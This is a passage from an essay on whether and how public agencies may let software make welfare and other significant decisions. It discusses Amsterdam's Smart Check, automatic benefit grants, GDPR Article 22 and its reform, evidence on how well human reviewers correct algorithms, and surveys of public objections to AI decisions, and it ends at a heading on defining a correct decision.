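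The elected council had no vote on the project, which would have been a problem even if the pilot had gone well. The council could have solved this by debating the project openly and approving both the system and its measure of fairness. But around 35,000 Amsterdammers, a small minority of the city, were receiving welfare at the end of 2024, so councillors might have approved a burden that most voters would never bear. After the SyRI judgment, a vote couldn't be the only safeguard. Applicants would also have needed to know that the model had flagged them and why, and to have a way to dispute it.

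With those conditions met, a successful Smart Check would have been easier to defend than the caseworkers it replaced. Engin and colleagues might still object, because they want people to take part in any decision that involves coercive power, and investigators can search someone's finances and home. Susienka's argument seems weaker here than in a courtroom, because choosing whom to investigate doesn't condemn anyone and a person would still have carried out the investigation.

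The question of whether the model may decide arose during the pilot, before anyone could know how well it worked. If the model decided which applicants went to investigators, as Lighthouse Reports says, some people faced real investigations so that the city could test its software, and someone had to be entitled to impose that risk on them.

### The case for automation, and systems that only say yes

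De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The Dutch labour inspectorate estimated in 2021 that about 35% of households entitled to basic social assistance weren't receiving it. People who don't apply lose as much money as people whom a caseworker wrongly refuses, but they don't appear in an office's error rate because the office never made a decision about them.

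Automation can help welfare recipients. Since 2019, Estonia has offered new parents family benefits without waiting for an application. American schools give free meals to children whose families already receive food assistance, without making them apply again. In March 2025, France began filling in claimants' incomes on the forms for two of its main benefits, which saves claimants work and prevents reporting mistakes that later lead to debts.

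Automation can also spare people a long wait and an unsympathetic caseworker. Delay itself harms a family waiting for rent money, and a decision as quick as those in Trelleborg may matter more to them than having a person make it.

Most objections to automated decisions are much weaker when the software can grant claims but not refuse them. Few people feel wronged when they are paid without a hearing, and Michigan's claimants wouldn't have sued over an automatic payment. Officials can still review every claim the software doesn't approve. Someone who agrees with Susienka that a refusal needs a person behind it might not require one for a grant.

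Suppose the benefits office from the earlier examples let its system grant claims but sent the claims it didn't grant to caseworkers. If the caseworkers caught 100 of the system's 150 wrongful denials but added 40 wrongful grants to its 250, the loss would be 50 × 5 + 290 × 1 = 540. That is lower than the 1,000 for the system alone and the 780 for caseworkers who used its ranking. The arrangement would work less well if caseworkers assumed that anyone the system hadn't approved was probably ineligible.

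Automatic grants can go wrong too. If an agency pays someone by mistake and asks for the money back three years later, that person now has a debt. Robodebt itself began as an attempt to recover overpayments. An agency that automates grants therefore needs a rule about who covers the cost of its mistakes. Somebody also has to authorise automatic payments, because they spend public money. Software used to find people who haven't claimed may need much the same private records as software used to find fraud.

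A program that renews welfare payments every month also refuses people whenever it stops renewing them. For someone who depends on the money, a missed payment is a refusal, even if the software labels it something else.

### New laws in Europe and America

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts grants and refusals in the same category. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Act sets standards for these systems' accuracy and human oversight. But according to its preamble, classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other laws, so a city could meet every technical standard and still lack permission to use the system.

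The Act wouldn't have settled Amsterdam's dispute about fairness either. Deman (2026) argues that the Act is poorly suited to preventing discrimination in the legal sense. It can reduce bias in algorithms, but what counts as discrimination still depends on existing equality law.

In Britain, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the government require banks to identify benefit claimants whose accounts suggest that they may not qualify, for example because they have too much in savings. Unlike Robodebt, this scheme has explicit approval from parliament. People can still object that most of the claimants whose accounts the banks check have done nothing suspicious, and that objection would apply even if the scheme made few errors.

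A 2025 American law treats approvals and refusals differently. By January 2027, states must require many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to work, study or volunteer. Where possible, a state must use records available to it to confirm that someone meets the requirement, without asking her for more information. If it can't, it must notify her and give her 30 days to respond before it refuses or ends her coverage, and she can ask for a hearing.

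Many people in Michigan didn't effectively have these protections. But the protections help only if the records are good or people receive and understand the letters. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost their coverage, although researchers found that more than 95% of the people it targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

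## Whether a human reviewer answers the permissibility question

The right to ask for a hearing puts a person back into a process that might otherwise run on matched records, and many laws on automated decisions do something similar. Some people want a reviewer because they distrust the software and expect the reviewer to catch its mistakes, while others think software should not refuse anyone and expect the reviewer to make that decision. A reviewer who only clicks "confirm" may meet the legal requirement without doing what either group expects.

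### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone. Article 22 applies to a decision about a person if it rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Refusing someone a benefit or rejecting her online credit application has such effects.

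An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. None of these exceptions depends on how well the software decides, so Article 22, as written, is a rule about permission. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

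The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves room for evasion, because an office could have someone glance at each refusal before sending it. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities responded that a person's involvement must be meaningful. They also read the article as a ban that organisations must obey even if nobody invokes it.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in Schufa in December 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company therefore also can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to the bank's staff.

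Outsiders can't easily tell how strongly a reviewer relies on a score. Ben Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the software is really deciding. But reviewers should usually agree with software that is usually right. In the earlier example, the benefits office's system made 400 mistakes in 10,000 claims, so perfect reviewers would overrule it 4% of the time. If reviewers overruled it 10% of the time to prove their independence, at least 600 of their 1,000 reversals would be wrong.

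### Britain's change and the EU's unfinished reform

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Rijo explains, organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved. The safeguards include a chance to have a person intervene. A British lender no longer has to meet one of the three exceptions before letting software refuse loans. But an applicant who wants a person to look at her case has to ask, so this safeguard, like the Digital Services Act's rule on complaints, mainly protects people who complain.

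The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper from a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, national governments first dropped the change, then took up a milder version. Their May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026*, restored the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its preamble would let a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision.

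The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree on a new one. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that a separate law has already delayed the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027.

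### How well people correct algorithms

All these rules assume that a reviewer who takes the job seriously will do some good. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms and tested that assumption against the evidence. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He concludes that people can't reliably give the protection that any of these policies are meant to provide.

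One reason is that people stop looking for problems themselves. Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit and gave some of the students an automated aid that pointed out events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

An AI system's errors can mislead experts too. Amirhossein Kiani and colleagues gave 11 pathologists a program meant to help them tell two kinds of liver cancer apart. It didn't clearly improve their accuracy overall, because they did better when the program was right and worse when it was wrong. In London, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched police use live facial recognition. The officers did some good by rejecting 16 of the system's 42 matches, but they judged the other 26 credible enough to act on, and 14 of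 the 22 people they managed to stop were the wrong person.

Judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, usually to detain someone whom the algorithm would have released, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some of these judges may have known something relevant that the score left out, but that is a less convincing explanation for the racial gap.

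Explaining the algorithm to reviewers doesn't reliably help. In experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

Language models seem to cause similar problems. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult diagnoses from GPT-4o, but the researchers had put errors into the diagnoses that half of the doctors saw for three of the six cases. The doctors who were given the errors averaged 73%, and the others 85%. The trial shows that training doesn't make reviewers immune to a model's mistakes, but it had no group working without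 AI, so it doesn't show whether the model's advice did more harm than good overall. An office could test its own reviewers by planting mistakes in their files.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with various kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for human review, since offices often buy software because it outperforms their staff. Green makes the same point when he says that checking a superior system's prediction is harder than making one's own.

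Some evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when a technical fault had made it wrong. The staff could see other information about the family, which people in laboratory studies often can't. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on bad advice if the program made them think first, for instance by having them decide before seeing its suggestion. Participants liked these designs the least. So human review can be useful, but an office has to design it carefully and check that it works.

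### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Green thinks that requiring a human reviewer can do harm beyond the mistakes the reviewer misses. The requirement reassures the public, so officials no longer have to show that the algorithm is good enough to use or that it should influence the decision at all.

Green's main example is a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences. The court needed to decide whether a statistical prediction may add years to someone's prison term, but it relied on the judge's discretion and avoided a clear answer.

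A score can also change a judge's priorities. In an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, Green and Yiling Chen found that showing people a risk score made them give more weight to risk in simulated government decisions, including whether to release a defendant before trial. A court that introduces risk scores may therefore make its judges more cautious, even though no legislature voted for that change.

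Reviewers are also convenient people to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but its leaders had chosen the system. Similarly, after the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez but not the company.

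### Three jobs for one person

Laws that require "human review" usually leave unclear what the reviewer is for. She might catch errors, take responsibility for the decision or hear the person it affects. These jobs require different things, and a reviewer can do one well without doing the others at all.

| Job | What the reviewer needs | Someone who does only this job |
|---|---|---|
| Catch errors | Time, and information or skill that the system lacks | A checker who corrects files but whom claimants can never reach |
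| Take responsibility | Power to change the decision, and consequences if it is wrong | A manager who answers for every refusal but hasn't read the files |
| Hear the affected person | Contact with her, and a duty to consider what she tells them | An officer who listens carefully and then confirms a mistaken refusal |

Catching errors mainly affects how well the office decides. Responsibility and hearings also affect whether it may refuse people in this way. Even the manager in the table wouldn't bear the moral weight of the refusals in the way Susienka asks.

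Adding a reviewer can improve a claimant's standing, meaning her ability to be heard and get an answer from someone in charge, while making decisions less accurate. Suppose again that 6,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 claimants qualify, and that the system refuses 3,900 people, 150 of them wrongly. Each of the 3,900 now talks with an officer who can reverse the refusal. The officers reverse 400 refusals, 60 of them correctly, which is about four times as many correct reversals as random selection would produce. But there are now 90 wrongful denials and 590 wrongful grants, for a loss of 90 × 5 + 590 = 1,040, slightly more than the system's 1,000.

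With those weights, each correct reversal reduces the loss by 5 units and each mistaken one adds 1, so the officers reduce the total loss only if more than one in six reversals is correct. The hearings may be worth having even though they add 40 units of loss through less accurate decisions, or about 0.01 for each person heard. Someone who values a conversation at 0.07 units, as in the earlier example, would accept that.

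The reverse can also happen. Suppose the company that sells the software has its own staff secretly recheck every refusal, and they do as well as the caseworkers who reduced the loss to 540. The decisions would be much better. But a private company's employees would be settling claims that the law gives to the city's committees, and a refused claimant couldn't find out who they were or speak to them.

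### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green would make public agencies justify an algorithm in two stages before they adopt it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm should have any part in the decision. He would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted, given the stakes.

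Software can make most decisions that need little discretion if the algorithm is trustworthy, and too much human involvement may make them worse. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may give them the algorithm only as far as research shows it helps. An agency that plans to rely on reviewers must also test them, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. After launch, it must keep recording when officials overrule the software.

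In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve the algorithm before the agency can use it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at an open meeting and can reject it.

This plan deals with the two questions much more directly than a reviewer does. The tests measure how well officials and software decide together, while the banned uses and the public vote concern whether the agency may use the software at all. Under this plan, Amsterdam's council would have voted on Smart Check before the pilot, which might have spared the city some of its trouble.

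However, the plan puts most of the burden of proof on the software. Amsterdam's analysis found that its caseworkers were biased too, and an agency whose staff decide badly shouldn't be able to keep relying on them just because nobody has tested them. Approval in advance also can't help a claimant whose payslip went missing last week. She would still need somebody to call, and Green doesn't propose abolishing human oversight.

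### Has the right to a human decision failed?

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) examines the reasons for the right in Article 22, such as ensuring accurate decisions and protecting people's dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He would replace a general right to a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, with human involvement before, after and above the loop. At the benefits office, this could mean a public debate about the cutoff before the system starts, appeals after it decides, and an auditor with the power to switch it off.

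His conclusion is easiest to accept when the concern is accuracy, because Green's evidence supports it. But much of that evidence is about whether people improve on an algorithm's predictions when they have little to add, and a hearing can give the reviewer a fact that the software never had. A hearing can also matter to someone who loses her case, and error rates don't measure that.

The right may also have failed partly because organisations ignored it. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts without any human review. The software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and 171 French drivers complained, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority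 fined Uber under Article 22 and a rule on informing people. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber is appealing.

Nobody reviewed the drivers' cases, so the episode isn't evidence that human review doesn't work. Article 22 also let the regulator act without first proving that Uber's software was inaccurate. But the fine came four years after the end of the period it covered, too late to help a driver who had needed her account back within a week.

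The best reply to Adams-Prassl is therefore to defend a narrower right. A person facing a serious decision could be entitled to put her case, if possible before the decision takes effect, to someone with the time to consider it and the power to reverse the decision. Adams-Prassl may not disagree, since he wants people to be able to contest automated decisions, and somebody has to consider what they say. Such a right would be useful to a driver accused of fraud even if the software were nearly always correct, because it may be wrong about her and she may be the only one who can explain why.

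## What people object to when they object to AI decisions

A driver whom Uber's software flags for fraud may want a person to hear her side even if the software is nearly always right. Another driver may not care whether a person reviews his account as long as the result is correct. Psychologists and other researchers have tried for most of the past decade to find out how common each attitude is.

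In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies of how people feel about machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants were generally against it, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. They stayed against it even when they learned that a machine's decision had turned out well. They may have objected on principle, but they could also reasonably have thought the machine had been lucky, since one good outcome doesn't show that a machine reliably decides well.

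Lubars and Tan's 2019 survey of 100 tasks had a similar ambiguity. They tested whether four factors could explain how much machine help people wanted: motivation to do the task oneself, its difficulty, its risks, and trust in the machine. Trust was the factor most closely correlated with people's preferences. But someone can distrust software because it makes mistakes or because they doubt that it serves their interests, and better software would address only the first concern.

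### Asking twice about the same job

Simon Friis and James Riley designed their survey, *Performance or Principle* (2025), to separate the two kinds of objection. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they gave each of 2,357 American adults a sample of jobs from a list of 940 occupations. Participants rated their support for using AI in each job, first with AI as it was, and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. An objection that disappeared the second time was presumably about performance.

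The business school's article *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that the public supported automating 30% of the occupations (about 280) with the AI of 2025, and 58% (about 545) with better and cheaper AI. Support for AI that helps workers without replacing them was much higher, rising from about 94% to nearly 96%.

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but their headline figures support a somewhat weaker claim. At first, the public did not support using AI in 70% of occupations. The promise of better AI reduced that to 42%, which removed 40% of the resistance. Support may also have grown for other occupations, but not enough for them to count as supported, so performance could matter more than this calculation suggests.

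The second scenario also changed both cost and performance, so some participants may have come to support automating a job because it would be cheaper, not because the AI would do it better. And the percentages refer to occupations, not workers, so a job that employs a few thousand people counts as much as one that employs millions.

### The jobs that stay off limits

That leaves 42% of occupations that the public wouldn't support automating even if AI were better and cheaper. People were ambivalent about most of these, which ranged from nuclear reactor operators to bakers. But Friis and Riley found strong moral opposition to automating about 12% of all occupations.

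They measured this opposition on a moral repugnance scale from 1 to 7. A high score means that people think using AI in a job is inherently wrong, whatever its benefits. The scale covers concerns about human dignity and betrayal, and the belief that some things are forbidden. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the survey, lists the highest and lowest scores.

| Job | Average score out of 7 |
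|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare staff | 5.86 |
| Marriage counsellors and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Hearing officers and administrative law judges | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Transport planners | 2.38 |
| Search-engine marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

The fourth row matters most for welfare decisions, because hearing officers and administrative law judges hear appeals when an American agency refuses someone a benefit. The public apparently finds automating their work about as repugnant as automating a marriage counsellor's.

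The exact order at the top is unreliable. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or only about 25 per occupation. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 1.8 points, the average for one occupation could easily be off by 0.7, which is more than the difference between clergy and athletes. The 3.45-point gap between hearing officers and file clerks, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

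A high score may not always express a moral objection, either. Machines have outrun sprinters for more than a century, but nobody thinks a motorcycle is a better sprinter. Replacing the runners in a race would be pointless rather than immoral, because the purpose of a race is for people to run it. It is similarly hard to say what it would mean for an AI system to outperform a priest.

Friis and Riley also compare people's repugnance at using AI in an occupation with AI's ability to do the work. In "moral friction zones", such as school psychology and fraud examination, people reject AI even though it is capable of the work. "Latent zones" are occupations where people would accept AI but it isn't yet good enough, such as cashier and conveyor operator. Amsterdam's Smart Check did part of a fraud examiner's job, so many Americans might have shared the Participation Council's dislike of it.

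The occupations the public wants to protect tend to pay more, and they employ disproportionately many white people and women. Friis and Riley warn that public resistance could therefore increase economic and racial inequality, though it might slightly reduce gender inequality. Government rules based on these ratings would protect a well-paid therapist's job but not a file clerk's.

### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

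*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* seems at first to contradict Friis and Riley. An early version reported on Americans' attitudes to four uses of AI. For three of them (AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI), most opponents disregarded the possible risks and benefits, which suggests they objected on principle.

The later version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers four studies, shows how both findings can be true. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed a given use outright. Most of these opponents showed three signs of a moral conviction: better consequences wouldn't change their view, the amount of AI involved didn't matter to them, and they thought the use was wrong everywhere. But most opponents can be a small part of the public. If 20% of people oppose a use of AI and 60% of those say that nothing would change their minds, the people who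 say so make up 12% of the public.

People with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. The imaginary caseworker who believed claimants were owed a hearing but complained about errors may therefore be typical.

People who objected to one use of AI also tended to object to the others, and a single general attitude explained their answers better than separate worries about each use. The early version treats this as support for the idea that people form the moral attitude first and find reasons for it afterwards. That may be so, but the same pattern would appear if people had one carefully considered objection that applied to every use, for example that AI companies already have too much power. Refusing to weigh benefits isn't evidence of poor reasoning either, since most people who oppose forced labour wouldn't reconsider if it became more productive.

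The convictions predicted behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI could benefit them. Those whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less. However, declining to use AI yourself is different from objecting when a public office uses it on you.

### The reasons people give

Other researchers have asked people to explain their views. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, surveyed 197 people. About half considered AI in five jobs, and the rest considered five health tools for personal use. Participants said whether each system should be developed, why, and what would change their minds. About 83% favoured developing an AI that provided IT support, 52% an AI lawyer and 38% an AI elementary school teacher.

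Mun and colleagues had a language model sort the explanations into cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, and rule-based ones, such as the belief that children need a human teacher. Rule-based reasons appeared in 30% of the explanations about the teacher and 22% of those about the lawyer, more than for any other use. Other things being equal, people who gave a rule-based reason were over 20 percentage points less likely to want the system developed.

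These categories divide the objections differently from the distinction between performance and principle. One participant would have turned against the AI lawyer if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work". This is a worry about harmful effects, but it would still apply if the AI made no errors. Effects on society, including job losses, were the most common concern among people who rejected a use of AI.

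One of the five jobs was to interview people and determine whether they qualify for government programmes, which is close to what the benefits office does. Participants mentioned fairness in 74% of the explanations for that job, but not always as an objection to AI, since one hoped that it would be less biased than people. Another would accept such a system for screening applications "but not for making decisions". This participant distinguished advice from delegation and didn't mention accuracy.

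Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, measured how much such concerns add to ordinary worries about risk. They listed 100 ways to use or treat AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. 589 American adults each saw 12 of them, marked which were risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable each one was.

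Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 items. Adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%. Reduced accountability made a clear difference when organisations used AI but not when individuals used it in their own lives. This is consistent with people caring about who answers for decisions made about them.

The 91.4% probably makes the theory look stronger than it is, because someone who dislikes a use of AI may tick every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by giving equal weight to the people who accepted each use and the people who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot.

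### Killing without a human decision

One would most expect principled objections to AI in its military uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) looked for them in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The survey covered six military uses. The mildest included finding enemy supply routes in satellite images and recommending safe evacuation routes. In others, AI identified targets for air strikes or suggested ways to attack, and in the last it detected and destroyed enemy units without human intervention.

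Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones and fell as the AI system did more by itself. The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country.

Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition by asking how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. People who agreed more strongly were less willing to accept the fully autonomous weapon, but they weren't much more hostile to military AI in general. General support depended more on whether people thought AI was good for society, and then on how ready they were to use military force.

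People who saw greater dangers in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military use as a strategic necessity. If so, asking people whether AI is dangerous is a poor way to find out who objects to delegating decisions to it.

The three statements may not fully separate objections of principle from other objections. Someone could call autonomous weapons morally unacceptable because she expects them to mistake civilians for soldiers, and she might change her mind about a weapon that never did. Jungherr and colleagues say that testing such objections would require questions that vary the weapon's expected performance, its legality and the harm to civilians.

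### What people would hand over themselves

Friis and Riley didn't ask people about automating their own jobs, but Shao and colleagues came close in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). They asked workers how much they wanted AI to automate 844 tasks from their own occupations, then plotted the answers against experts' ratings of what AI could do. They put tasks that AI could do but workers wanted to keep in a "red light" zone, and classed tasks that workers wanted to hand over but AI couldn't yet do as opportunities for research.

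Many of the workers welcomed automation as a chance to spend more time on valuable work. But Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) report in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that the workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary.

These wishes can differ sharply from those of the people the decisions affect. A caseworker might be delighted to have an AI system write every refusal, while a claimant who is refused wants a caseworker to write it.

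Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each about nine tasks from different parts of life. They mainly wanted to know how much of a task people would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than tasks involving their health or work. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation, regardless of how capable the AI was assumed to be.

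Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. They asked it to carry out the task or act for them in 48% of these answers, and asked for help or suggestions in 66% (an answer could include both). Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they stay involved, supervise it or have the final say. But participants explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did in only 8.8% of the answers. The others may have taken that right for granted or not wanted it.

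Participants had the right to delegate all of these tasks. Someone who asks an agent to book her flights gives it permission by asking, but we learn little from that about whether she would let the city's software deny her rent assistance.

### Whether people believed in the better machine

Friis and Riley's second question has the same weakness as the zero-error test, because a participant who kept picturing a fallible chatbot would seem to object on principle. Participants may also have disagreed about what "better" included. Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that a more intelligent system isn't necessarily more moral, so some people could accept that an AI therapist was more skilled and still expect it to exploit its patients.

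Disbelief would make principled opposition look more common than it is, and other errors could make support look too high. Riley warns that it is easy to approve of automation as a thought experiment, and that people may be less comfortable once it starts happening. So the 12% and the 58% could both be overestimates.

A rating for a whole occupation also covers many different decisions. A hearing officer schedules hearings, reads files, questions claimants and rules on their appeals. Someone could happily let software schedule hearings and read files but be appalled at letting it rule on appeals, though they might feel differently about a program that could only grant appeals. The task mattered a great deal in the military survey, where the same people gave very different answers about satellite images and about killing.

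More precise survey questions would still measure only perceived legitimacy, which doesn't give an agency the power to let software decide appeals. If permission depends on democratic authorisation, voters may choose to reserve a decision for people, but they would have to do so through a legislature.

### A better experiment

A better experiment would ask about one decision, such as a benefits office's refusal to help with someone's rent. Everyone would read about the same refusal, but the researchers would randomly vary four details:

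- whether a caseworker or a program made the decision
- whether that decision-maker gets 400, 40 or none of every 10,000 claims wrong
- whether a statute gave it the power to decide, or an outside company put it in place without asking anyone
- whether the claimant could put her case to a person able to reverse the decision

The cost would be the same in all 24 versions. With 2,400 participants, about as many as Friis and Riley had, each version would get 100 ratings.

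If people rated the program as highly as the caseworker when neither made mistakes, their objections to it were probably about performance. If the program still scored lower, something else about it bothered them. If an unauthorised caseworker lost as many points as an unauthorised program, people were objecting to the missing authority rather than to the machine. The surveys above can't detect this last possibility because none of them varied who had given the system its power.

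The researchers would also need to make the error rates believable. They could show participants a run of old cases with the correct outcomes, then ask how many mistakes they expected in the next hundred. Excluding everyone who doubted the figures would distort the result, since people who dislike machines are probably the most likely to doubt them. It would be better to show stronger evidence to a randomly chosen group of participants and see whether it changed their ratings.

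Finally, participants should have something to lose. Pan and colleagues' Facebook users judged decisions about other people's posts, and most of Friis and Riley's participants presumably weren't planning to replace a priest. Researchers could instead offer a small bonus to participants who meet certain rules, refuse it to some who qualify, and let them choose whether a person or a more accurate program reviews their complaint. They should also recruit people who have claimed benefits, because few people in a national sample have depended on an official decision to pay their rent.

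## Testing whether a system decides well

Researchers can tell survey participants that a program gets 400 of every 10,000 claims wrong, but a benefits office has to measure the real error rate. Before it can count mistakes, it has to define a mistake, decide how serious each kind is, and choose whose record the program has to beat. A test can then show whether the program decides well, but not whether the office may use it.

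### Systems that simply don't work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that scholars and policymakers often debate the ethics of an AI system without asking whether it works. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, mostly check that it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely mention whether it can identify good employees. Raji and colleagues studied 283 cases in which the technology's failure had reportedly done harm. They sort such failures into attempts at tasks no software could do (such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal), faulty engineering, breakdowns after launch, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

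One example began in 2014, when the BBC found that some international students in Britain were paying others to sit their English exams. ETS, which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for more cheats. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If that share of the "invalid" results was wrong, ETS made between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations.

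Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so it doesn't belong on the market. This is convincing for the worst cases, but many systems work to some extent, and someone has to decide how well they need to work. Raji and colleagues accept that people can disagree about this, and that engineers make a value judgment when they choose which errors to avoid. They also called worries about very capable AI premature, but that claim is much less convincing now that language models outscore generalist doctors on some written cases.

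### Compared with whom?

The benefits office could compare its program with an average caseworker, a competent one, a caseworker who uses the program, or the whole existing process, including appeals. If the program would replace the existing process, the office needs to know how well that process works. A competent person is the better comparison when the law sets a certain standard. Britain's self-driving law, for example, requires cars to match careful and competent drivers.

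Whether a system is judged to decide well can depend on what it is compared with. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the research group Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tried the models on its own work, neither met the standard it sets for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that benchmarks often measure progress over earlier models rather than performance against people.

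A comparator can also be too easy to beat. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested AI systems on 100 cases drawn from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Even the highest rate was below the 37% for doing nothing. But for most of these patients the real alternative was a doctor, so the study also tested doctors.

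### What counts as a correct decision?

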